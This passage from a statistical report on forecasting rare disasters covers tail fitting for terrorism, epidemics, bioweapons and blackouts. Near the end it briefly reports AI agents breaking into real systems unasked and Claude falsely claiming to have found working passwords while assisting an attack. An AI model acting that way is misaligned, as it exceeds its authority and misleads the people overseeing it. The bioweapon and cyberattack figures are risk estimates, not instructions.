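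The last step is to include the uncertainty about the tail in the forecast. In a *bootstrap*, the forecaster draws a new data set of the same size at random from the recorded events, allowing repeats, and refits the tail. Doing this thousands of times gives a range of probabilities.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, offers a more flexible curve called the *generalised Pareto distribution*:

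share of events above m that are of size x or larger = (1 + shape × (x − m)/scale)^(−1/shape)

If the shape is positive, the far tail behaves like a power law with alpha = 1/shape. If it is zero, the tail is exponential, and if it is negative, no event can be larger than m − scale/shape. The forecaster can therefore use the data to judge whether the tail is heavy, but has to estimate both the shape and the scale from the same few events.

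### An attack as deadly as September 11

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 attacks worldwide that killed at least one person between 1968 and 2007. They removed the attack on New York of September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their count, and used the remaining attacks to calculate the probability of at least one that deadly. The next deadliest, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

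The simplest version of the calculation uses only the formulas already given. The cut-off is ten deaths, 994 attacks killed at least that many people, and alpha is 1.4. An attack with 2,749 deaths is about 275 times the cut-off, so the share of these attacks expected to be at least that deadly is 275^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. Multiplying by 994 gives 0.38 expected attacks in forty years. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.38), or 32%.

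Clauset and Woodard also fitted a lognormal and a *stretched exponential*, whose tail can be heavier than an exponential's but is eventually lighter than a power law's. In a published comment, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the same attacks.

| Model | Chance of at least one such attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
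| Power law, cut-off re-estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential above 10 deaths | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal above 10 deaths | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| Separate power law for each type of weapon | 56% | 34% to 84% |
| Power law, a different terrorism database | 53% | 12% to 85% |
| Generalised Pareto above 10 deaths | 9% | 3% to 18% |
| Generalised Pareto above 50 deaths | 1% | 0% to 7% |
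| Generalised Pareto above 100 deaths | about 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

Clauset and Woodard's headline range of 11% to 35% comes from the first four rows. They concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier, meaning that an attack that large was not especially surprising given the record of smaller ones.

Very little of the spread comes from sampling error. With 994 attacks and a fixed cut-off, the standard error of alpha is about 0.04, and an error of that size would change the expected number of such attacks by less than a third. The choice of cut-off matters more. In 15% of the bootstrap runs, the best cut-off was four or five deaths instead of around ten, and alpha dropped to about 1.2. The distribution matters too, since the power law gives nearly three times the lognormal's probability and the likelihood-ratio tests didn't show that either fits better.

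Pooling different kinds of attack is another source of error. International attacks made up only 12% of the record, but their alpha was about 0.9. Estimated from those attacks alone, the chance of an attack as deadly as September 11 was 48%, compared with 35% for all attacks together. A part of the record can't be more likely than the whole to contain such an attack, so at least one estimate must be wrong, though their intervals overlap. A forecaster who pooled AI incidents from several domains could easily make the same mistake.

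Chemical and biological weapons had a 2% chance of producing such an attack, compared with 37% for explosives. Clauset and Woodard explain that chemical and biological attacks were so rare at every size that their heavy tail didn't make up for it. On these estimates, the crossover threshold between the two is above 2,749 deaths.

The range widened again when Clauset and Woodard forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021, because they also had to guess how many attacks there would be. Deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. The three distributions gave a 4% to 12% chance of another September 11 with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000. AI use is also growing quickly, so even a good estimate of alpha would leave much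 of the forecast uncertain.

### How many attacks resemble the largest one?

The journal printed six comments, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Reich and Porter objected that small attacks may reveal little about the largest. They noted that in the southern United States most rain comes from ordinary thunderstorms but the most extreme rain comes mainly from tropical storms, so using data on one to study the other would be questionable. They questioned whether the 853 attacks with more than ten deaths were really comparable to 9/11.

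Raising the cut-off to 100 leaves 33 attacks. The fitted shape is then −0.03, which implies that no attack could kill more than roughly 3,300 people and makes 2,749 deaths almost impossible. But the 90% interval for the shape runs from −0.45 to 0.25, so the same 33 attacks are also consistent with a power law with an alpha of 4. Reich and Porter prefer the higher cut-off as the conservative choice because it reduces bias, and accept that it makes the estimate noisier.

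Mohler (2013) found a similar bend among attacks with explosives. A single power law gave a 37% chance of an attack as deadly as September 11, but a law that became steeper above 80 deaths gave about 4%. The usual way of choosing the cut-off can miss such a bend because it relies on the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which are both close to their limit in the far tail. However, Mohler chose the 80-death point by eye, and only 43 attacks were above it.

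The counts give the critics some support. With September 11 removed, an alpha of 1.4 predicts about 104 attacks with more than 50 deaths, 40 with more than 100, and four with at least 500. The record has 102, 33 and one (the Sinjar bombing). The shortfall may just be luck. With September 11 included, the record has two attacks with at least 500 deaths, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five.

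The intervals in the table may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's method on simulated data whose true probabilities they knew. The 90% intervals contained the true probability about 90% of the time in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

Clauset and Woodard (2013) called the comments "excellent points worthy of future investigation" in their *Rejoinder* and agreed that accurate estimates are difficult. Their paper had already acknowledged that the lognormal and the stretched exponential were as plausible as the power law.

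Forecasters could estimate how often attacks killed more than 50 people without fitting a tail, because they had 102 such attacks to count. The estimates diverged only for an attack more than five times as large as any other on record. A forecaster should therefore check how far the threshold is beyond the data before debating which curve to fit. In most AI domains, the threshold is well beyond the largest recorded harm.

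### Averaging over an uncertain alpha

When alpha is uncertain, using its middle value underestimates the chance of very large events. Suppose alpha is equally likely to be 1 or 3. With alpha = 1, an event has a 1% chance of reaching 100 times the minimum size, and with alpha = 3 the chance is one in a million. The average of the two is about 0.5%. Using the average alpha of 2 gives 0.01%, which is about fifty times too low. The estimate is about five times too low at ten times the minimum size and about 500 times too low at a thousand times.

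Nearly all of the 0.5% comes from the possibility that alpha is 1. Even a small chance of a heavy tail can account for most of the probability. With only a 5% chance that alpha is 1 and a 95% chance that it is 3, the probability would still be 0.05%. Using the average alpha, 2.9, would give a probability more than 300 times lower. The forecaster should calculate the probability for each plausible alpha and then average the results.

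Predicting which domain comes first requires one more precaution. Suppose the domain with the uncertain alpha has one event a year above the minimum, and a rival domain reaches the same threshold 0.001 times a year. If alpha is 1, the uncertain domain comes first 91% of the time, and if alpha is 3, it comes first 0.1% of the time. Its overall chance is the average of these, about 46%. Using the average alpha would give 9%, and averaging the exceedance rates before comparing the domains would give 83%. (The 83% does apply to disasters that come very soon, because an early disaster is itself evidence that alpha is low.)

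### Domains with no disaster on record

A forecaster can't calculate alpha without any large events, but years without a disaster still limit how high the rate can be. In a Poisson process, the chance of n years without a disaster is exp(−rate × n). This falls to 5% when rate × n is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n a year. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

ChatGPT came out about four years ago. If no AI disaster has reached the forecaster's threshold since then, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.75 a year, or one disaster every 16 months. Lowering the bound to 0.01 a year would take 300 years without such a disaster. The highest exceedance rate estimated earlier for chatbots or software was 0.3 a year, and even at that rate there would be a 30% chance of four years without one. The lack of disasters so far is therefore only weak evidence against even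 the most pessimistic of those estimates.

The bound is even looser if the rate has been rising. If the rate is proportional to use, and use has doubled every year, the four years together contain only about 1.9 times as much use as the latest year alone. The upper bound on the current rate is then 1.6 a year instead of 0.75.

White (2013), another of the commenters, gives an example of how a clean record can mislead. In 1864 no American president had ever been assassinated, so a forecast based only on the record would have been zero assassinations in the next forty years. Three presidents were assassinated between 1865 and 1901. The rule of three would have done somewhat better, since 75 years without an assassination gives an upper limit of 0.04 a year, or 1.6 in forty years. But the rule assumes that the rate stays constant, and in 1864 the country was in the middle of a civil war.

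### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, but counting them does not by itself lower the upper bound on the disaster rate. Suppose that 20 security breaches in four years came close to causing a disaster and none did. The rule of three, applied to breaches instead of years, gives an upper bound of 3 disasters per 20 breaches. At five breaches a year, that is 0.75 disasters a year, the same bound that the four years without a disaster gave without any data on breaches.

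Near misses help a forecaster estimate the rate of disasters only if the forecaster knows something about what stopped them. If a near miss becomes a disaster only when two safeguards both fail, and tests show that each fails one time in ten, five near misses a year imply 0.05 disasters a year, assuming the safeguards fail independently. If one flaw disables both, the rate could be as high as 0.5.

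Records of near misses are also incomplete. Gill (2013) points out that terrorism databases consist mostly of attacks that happened, because attackers cancel or change their plans and governments sometimes have reasons not to report the plots they stop. AI companies may have similar reasons to keep quiet about failures they catch in time.

### Borrowed distributions

Another option is to borrow a severity distribution from something older, as the last section did with the CrowdStrike outage. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls these "lookalike distributions". One example is a warehouse that replaces conventional picking robots with AI-driven ones. The forecaster starts with the distribution for the old robots and adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution:

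share for AI = (1 − ε) × share for the old system + ε × share for extreme failures

Experts choose ε and the shape of the heavy tail, and the forecaster revises both as data on the AI system arrive. A simpler version starts with the old distribution unchanged, refits it to the new data, and switches to a heavier-tailed one if the fit is poor. Perrier demonstrates the approach on a simulated delivery business, so it still needs to be tested on real AI failures.

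The approach assumes that the old system resembles the new one in the part of the distribution being estimated. This may well be true for ordinary delays, but the old system may contribute almost nothing to an estimate for disasters. Suppose the old robots never cause losses of 100 times the minimum size, ε is 1%, and the extreme failures follow a power law with alpha = 1 from the same minimum. The chance that a failure of the AI system reaches that size is then 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000, and both percentages are expert guesses. Correcting such guesses takes many observations. By the rule of three, the warehouse would need about 300 failures without an extreme one just to show with 95% confidence that ε is below 1%.

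### Scenarios

*Dark Speculation* proposes a method for assessing disasters that have no precedent. One group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. Repeating the process moves events from those nobody has imagined to those people have imagined but not yet seen. The paper's mathematical model supports keeping the writers and underwriters independent, presumably so that nobody has to judge the plausibility of their own story.

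The method has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In one 2024 exercise, a federal programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the quantity of explosive and the direction of the wind.

In that exercise, the insurers had to estimate the losses if the bomb went off, but not the chance that anyone would set it off, and a forecaster needs both. Insurers can make a reasonable estimate of severity because they know which buildings they insure. They have no comparable records for estimating how often AI will help someone build a weapon.

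Adding up scenarios also assumes that the list covers most of the ways a disaster could happen and counts none of them twice. If the writers think of twenty cyberattacks and two failures in hospitals, cyberattacks may look more likely to come first only because they were easier to imagine. Detail can also mislead, because people tend to find a vivid story more believable even though every added detail makes it less probable.

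### Dragon kings and physical limits

All these methods leave open whether the largest events follow the same law as the rest. The physicist Didier Sornette argues that some do not. He calls them *dragon kings*, events that a separate mechanism makes much larger than the smaller events would suggest. One of his examples is Paris, which is far bigger than you would expect from the sizes of other French cities.

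Clauset and Woodard's results are evidence against treating September 11 as a dragon king, but Reich and Porter's are evidence for it. If Reich and Porter are right, a forecaster who used their fit would have given the attack almost no chance of happening. The forecaster could avoid this error by treating such attacks as a separate domain, but would then have only one event to learn from. One event in forty years is consistent with any rate from about 0.0006 to 0.14 a year.

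The most plausible dragon king in AI is probably a defect in a model that thousands of businesses share. A forecaster could learn little about how often such a defect occurs from a record of agents deleting a single customer's files, even if a power law fitted the number of deleted files well.

Physical limits would have the opposite effect and make very large events rarer than the power law predicts. Mohler notes that the fitted law for terrorism, applied to all attacks alike, leaves a 1% chance that the largest attack in a record of that length would kill 37,000 people or more, and doubts whether attacks with knives or guns could ever reach such numbers. Schoenberg (2013) suggests a *tapered Pareto* distribution, which researchers also use for earthquakes and wildfires. It multiplies the power law by an exponential factor:

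share of events of size x or larger = (x/m)^(−alpha) × exp(−(x − m)/c)

Here c sets the size at which the taper takes effect. If c were 1,000 deaths, the 32% chance from the simplest calculation would drop to about 2%. The same taper would reduce the number of attacks with at least 100 deaths by only 9%, too little to detect among about 40 attacks. We therefore can't tell from the data whether a taper exists, even though it would change the estimated chance more than tenfold. At a threshold of 50 deaths, the taper would hardly change the estimate.

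### Whether past attacks are a guide to AI

Using the terrorism record to forecast AI disasters also assumes that the harms people have caused without AI are a guide to those they will cause with it. Clauset and Woodard found that the power-law pattern lasted for forty years, through the rise of suicide attacks and the collapse of many terrorist groups, which gives some reason to expect it to survive another change in methods. Gill doubts that the record describes a single process. Home-grown terrorism declined sharply in Western Europe and appeared in Eastern Europe after the Soviet Union collapsed, so the data may mix several eras. *Dark Speculation* warns more generally against inferring future risks only from past experience, which it calls the "Lucretius problem".

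A forecaster can still use the old record as a baseline and state what AI is assumed to change. If AI let three times as many people carry out attacks without changing how deadly the attacks were, the exceedance rate would triple at every threshold. If AI instead made attacks deadlier, lowering alpha from 1.4 to 1.2, the rate would roughly triple at 2,749 deaths but rise by only 38% at 50 deaths. At a threshold of 50 deaths, the increase in attackers would therefore matter more than the increase in deadliness.

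## Estimating rare harms from biological weapons and infrastructure failure

Terrorists and criminals have killed very few people with biological agents, but a contagious pathogen could kill millions. Several failures of power grids and computer networks have cost billions of dollars, but hardly any have killed a hundred people. In both domains, a forecaster has to estimate the likelihood of events larger than almost any on record, and then how much AI adds to the risk.

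### The record of biological attacks

In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food at restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the early 1990s to spread biological agents, with no known deaths. RAND (2024) attributes the failure to a poor understanding of the bacterium. Aum's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used sarin, a chemical weapon. It killed 13 people and injured 5,500, the most of any attack in *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill.

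State biological weapons programs have killed more people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite records of Japanese attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War. The attacks caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

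Estimates of how often biological attacks happen differ, mostly because researchers count different things. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* lists 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020, or about four a year. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019, or about one every 18 months. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a report that lists 24 biological crimes over 25 years and 42 terrorist incidents over 42 years, many of them hoaxes or threats. The crimes caused one death in total, and the anthrax letters were the only terrorist incident that killed anyone. Fatal attacks therefore happened about 0.06 times a year, or once every 16 years.

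The forecast depends heavily on whether it starts from the frequency of all attacks or only fatal ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate from one attack a year with a tail exponent (alpha) of 0.5, which earlier researchers had fitted to chemical and biological terrorism together. If each attack killed at least one person, about 13 attacks should have killed ten or more people in 42 years, but none did. Starting from 0.06 fatal attacks a year, the expected number is 0.8, so a record of none would be unsurprising. The extrapolated chance of an attack killing at least 100,000 people is 0.3% a year using the higher frequency and 0.02% using the lower one.

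The exponent, alpha, is also doubtful. Millett and Snyder-Beattie illustrate it with Aum's attacks, which they say caused more than 1,000 casualties. That figure is only correct if it includes injuries, so an alpha that fits casualties may be far too low for deaths.

Both versions of the calculation are of little use for estimating the harm from contagious disease. The anthrax letters could harm only people who came into contact with the spores, whereas a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Influenza killed more than 50 million people in 1918 and the years after it, and smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many over the twentieth century. The closest modern precedent for a human-caused epidemic is probably the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed roughly 700,000 people and may have started with a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident. A forecaster should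 therefore treat contagious and non-contagious attacks as separate kinds of event, much like the dragon kings discussed earlier, and use other evidence to estimate the severity of the contagious ones.

### Fitted tails for epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average killed 4.9 million. To allow for the limit set by the world's population, they first stretched the scale of deaths so that 7.7 billion became infinity. They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched figures and converted the results back. (For tolls below about a hundred million, the stretching changes almost nothing.)

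The best fit used only the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. Its shape parameter was 1.62, so alpha is about 0.62, which means the tail is extremely heavy. One standard error either way gives an alpha between 0.47 and 0.91. Cirillo and Taleb calculate that epidemics above 200,000 deaths should kill 20.1 million people on average. The average in the record is lower, at 13.9 million, because the record probably lacks the very largest events.

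Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a lognormal distribution fits the same 72 epidemics just as well. A lognormal has a finite average even without a limit on size. Corral also estimated an alpha of 0.34 by fitting the power law only above 33,000 deaths, and showed that the estimate keeps rising as this cut-off rises, as it would with lognormal data. The power law did as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths.

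This dispute hardly matters for predicting the first serious disaster. The table applies both sets of published parameters to epidemics that have already killed 200,000 people.

| Deaths | Share that reach it, Cirillo and Taleb's tail | Share that reach it, Corral's lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 56% |
| 20 million | 13% | 12% |
| 1 billion | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The two curves would give very different averages if the death toll had no limit, but they nearly agree at any threshold a forecaster is likely to use.

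Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger data set, 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, and got an alpha of 0.71. The figure looks comparable with Cirillo and Taleb's but has a different unit. Marani and colleagues measured *intensity*, the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population. A disease that killed a million people in one year would be ten times as intense as one that killed a million over ten years, so the 0.71 can't go straight into a formula for total deaths. Their estimate of frequency is useful as a baseline, though. At recent rates of new outbreaks, they expect an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 about every 129 years and one as intense as the 1918 influenza about every 877 years. (These are the corrected figures. The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency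 of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), so older citations may differ.)

Natural outbreaks are still an imperfect guide to deliberate ones. The historical lists contain only epidemics that grew. Cirillo and Taleb's starts at 1,000 deaths and so leaves out MERS, which had killed 858 people. Such a list would also leave out an attack with a pathogen that infected three people and then died out. The fitted tail therefore describes only the size of epidemics that have already grown large, and applying it to all attacks overstates the severity of an average one.

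Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and treatments had changed how they end. On the other hand, attackers can choose their pathogen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that evolution tends to work against diseases that are both very lethal and very contagious, but an engineered disease need not be limited in this way. The history of plague and influenza also doesn't show how often people will try to start an epidemic, so a forecaster can borrow the shape of the severity distribution's tail from natural outbreaks but has to estimate the frequency from other evidence.

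### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Most published estimates of how often these harms will occur come from expert surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 highly ranked general forecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% on the assumption that a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test by early 2026.

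Most of the participants didn't expect a model to do that until after 2030. When the Institute and the testing organisation SecureBio checked, OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. There is some evidence that the experts' real forecast has not risen to 1.5% as a result. Parry, Williams and colleagues later put a similar question to 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, adding an alternative threshold of $1 trillion in damage. Their median was also 0.3%, even though a model had passed the virology test by then. This may be because they were a different panel and some didn't know about the result. More likely, people give a single test too much weight when a survey asks them to imagine a model passing it, and less once the result is one fact among many.

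The 77 forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The 0.3% median happens to match Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation from one attack a year, but I would not read much into that, since the higher frequency in that calculation fits the record so badly. Parry and colleagues' question also included laboratory accidents, which are not in the record of attacks.

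In the Institute's 2025 forecasts, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With two safeguards in place, the forecast fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline. One safeguard was to keep the most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). The other was to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Neither is fully in place. Developers still release capable models that anyone can download and modify, and the Belfer Center at Harvard notes that American screening rules don't bind all private suppliers.

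GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers by modelling attackers who work alone. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. By the report's estimate, this amounts to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, implying an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Another version of the report gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, so the result evidently depends a good deal on the assumptions.

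Forecasters also disagree about how quickly the probability of harm falls as the death toll rises. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 tournament, biology experts expected more bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the general forecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. Yet the experts gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, compared with the general forecasters' 0.8%. The experts' answers are consistent only if they expected accidents to cause much of the catastrophic risk, or thought that an attack that killed 100,000 people would probably go on to kill vastly more.

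Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm at 12% by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophe is the top level of the severity scale. The estimate works out to about 2.6% a year over five years. This is not the rate of epidemics with a million deaths, because the category also includes cyberattacks, and $100 billion in damage is enough to qualify.

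### The laboratory trial of novices

For a computer, passing a written test about virology is much easier than growing a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help with the physical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time, with safety filters off. The core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

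Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

But the trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with both no benefit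 and more than a doubling.

It also applies to the models of summer 2025, most of which came out before GPT-5. Later models can do more for the user. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks for AI agents, found that leading models already matched or beat human experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on a computer and found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of "4.16 times" is an odds ratio.) Neither result shows that novices could do physical laboratory work.

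No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small exercise in which novices wrote plans with help from one of two recent models. Reflection concluded that neither model helped them materially, but the exercise had few participants, one of them an outlier, and nobody tested the plans. Reflection says laboratory trials are under way.

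The novice trial also leaves out people who already have training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the benefit of AI may depend on the user's expertise, since an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues did not test whether participants could buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case.

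To turn a trial result into an attack rate, a forecaster could multiply the old rate by the improvement in success. A factor of 1.4 would raise 0.06 fatal attacks a year to about 0.08. This probably overstates the effect, because a would-be attacker can fail at many other steps. Parry and colleagues' forecasters allowed for this. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made success five times as likely, they raised their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.7%. After seeing the actual result, they lowered their estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%.

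### Accidents and attacks on infrastructure

AI could damage infrastructure by accident, through an error in a system that helps run it, or because someone used AI to attack it. These need separate estimates because accidents should become more common as operators hand more decisions to AI, while the number of attacks depends on how many people are both willing and able to carry them out. Some definitions also treat the two differently. The Metaculus questions, for example, exclude anything a human ordered.

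The blackout of August 2003 shows what an accident might look like. Overgrown trees touched power lines in Ohio, and a software bug had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room, so the operators didn't realise anything was wrong for over an hour. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. No AI was involved, but an AI system that filtered alarms could fail in the same way, and operators who had come to trust it might take even longer to notice.

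The most expensive deliberate case is NotPetya, a $10 billion attack that the Russian military aimed at Ukraine and that spread to shipping, drug and food companies. In the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, criminals encrypted the business computers of a company that carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution and paid a $4.4 million ransom. The attackers caused this large disruption without needing to control the pumps.

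### Tails for blackouts and cyber losses

Blackout records are long enough to fit the tail of the distribution of blackout sizes. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects earlier estimates, including exponents between 1.3 and 2.0 for the energy that North American customers went without. These exponents almost certainly describe the probability density, so alpha is one lower. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018) reports earlier American estimates of alpha between 0.8 and 1.3 for the number of customers affected.

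*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) measured the severity of cyberattacks by how many people's personal data each breach exposed. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used financial losses from 2008 to 2020 and found an alpha below 1 in nearly every industry.

| Data | Unit of size | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| North American blackouts, 1984–1998 | energy not supplied | 0.3 to 1.0 |
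| European outages | energy not supplied | 0.7 |
| European outages | power lost | 1.1 |
| American blackouts | customers affected | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Data breaches | personal records lost | 0.7 (± 0.1) |
| Cyber losses, 2008–2020 | dollars | below 1 |

Within the range of alpha for American customers, 1 in 40 blackouts is at least a hundred times the minimum size if alpha is 0.8, but only 1 in 400 if it is 1.3. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) supports the higher end of that range, where large blackouts are rarer, because methods that concentrate on the largest blackouts indicate a finite average size, which requires an alpha above 1. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* found that alpha also changes with the time of day, from 1.15 by day to 1.78 at night, presumably because a failure spreads further when the grid is carrying more power. If AI data centres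 kept grids heavily loaded around the clock, large blackouts might become more common even if no AI system made a mistake.

An alpha estimated in one unit doesn't apply to another. Suppose the cost of a data breach grew with the square root of the number of records lost, so that a hundred times as many records cost ten times as much. The alpha of 0.7 for records would then become 1.4 for dollars. The exponents for blackouts have the same problem, since the number of customers without power is a poor guide to how many of them will die.

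### Why these failures cost billions but kill few

A blackout costs a huge number of people a small amount each. If 50 million people each lose $100 to $200 in wages, sales and spoiled food, the total is $5 billion to $10 billion. Few are in danger, because hospitals have generators, machines usually stop safely and the power tends to come back within a day or two. Cyberattacks on businesses are similar. For example, NotPetya stopped cargo terminals and drug production but caused no confirmed deaths.

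Deaths from a blackout are also easy to miss. Officials linked at least 11 deaths to the 2003 blackout, but epidemiologists later estimated that New York City had about 90 more deaths than usual. The blackout would meet a 50-death threshold only if the statistical estimate were used instead of the official count.

If the 2003 blackout caused roughly 100 deaths, it cost $40 million to $100 million per death. Larger blackouts of the same kind would therefore reach the dollar minimum before the death minimum in both SB 53 and the lower Metaculus question. Under the LEAP panel's definition, they would reach the death minimum first. If excess deaths count, a repeat of 2003 would meet that definition while costing at most a tenth of its dollar minimum. The death toll may therefore be a better reason for the panel to rank infrastructure highly than the size of the financial losses.

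Infrastructure failures become much deadlier when people depend on the service to survive. During a winter storm in February 2021, millions of Texans lost power in freezing weather, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion. Fewer people lost power than in the 2003 blackout, so the temperature and the length of the outage mattered more than the number of people affected.

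Some infrastructure failures can also kill people directly. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. An AI error in a chemical plant or at a dam could reach a threshold of 1,000 deaths while causing far less than $200 billion in damage.

### Why cyber capability is not an event rate

AI systems have become much better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude got into only a few of the targets and sometimes claimed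 to have found passwords that didn't work. The agent breaches of 2026 have shown that models can get into real systems without anyone asking them to.

None of this gives a number of disasters per year. For that, a forecaster needs the number of serious attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the share of successes that do enough damage. Suppose there are 100 serious attempts a year on infrastructure, 1% succeed and one success in a hundred costs $1 billion. The exceedance rate is 0.01 a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 10%, the rate becomes 0.1. But if the extra successes come from less skilled attackers who get in and don't know what to do next, the share that cost $1 billion might fall to one in 500, and the rate would only double, to 0.02. (All these numbers are invented.)

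A capability test measures at most an attacker's chance of success, usually without defenders who notice the intrusion and respond. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses first. For the most capable attackers, skill was not the main obstacle. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, long before language models could help, yet governments have seldom done anything similar outside a war, presumably because they fear retaliation. Criminals mostly want to be paid, and the group that attacked Colonial Pipeline said publicly that it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. AI matters most if it gives the ability to carry out such attacks to people who neither fear retaliation nor mainly want money.

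### Exceedance rates for biological weapons and infrastructure

The estimates below use the same low and middle thresholds as the estimates for chatbots and software. The very high threshold is a million deaths. It has no dollar alternative because MIT's $100 billion is lower than the middle threshold's $200 billion. "Cyberattacks" includes attacks on ordinary companies because the software estimate covered only faulty updates.

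| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks that cost at least $1 billion | 0.02 a year | one event (the anthrax letters, including the clean-up) in an assumed 50 years |
| Fatal biological attacks | 0.06 a year | sourced |
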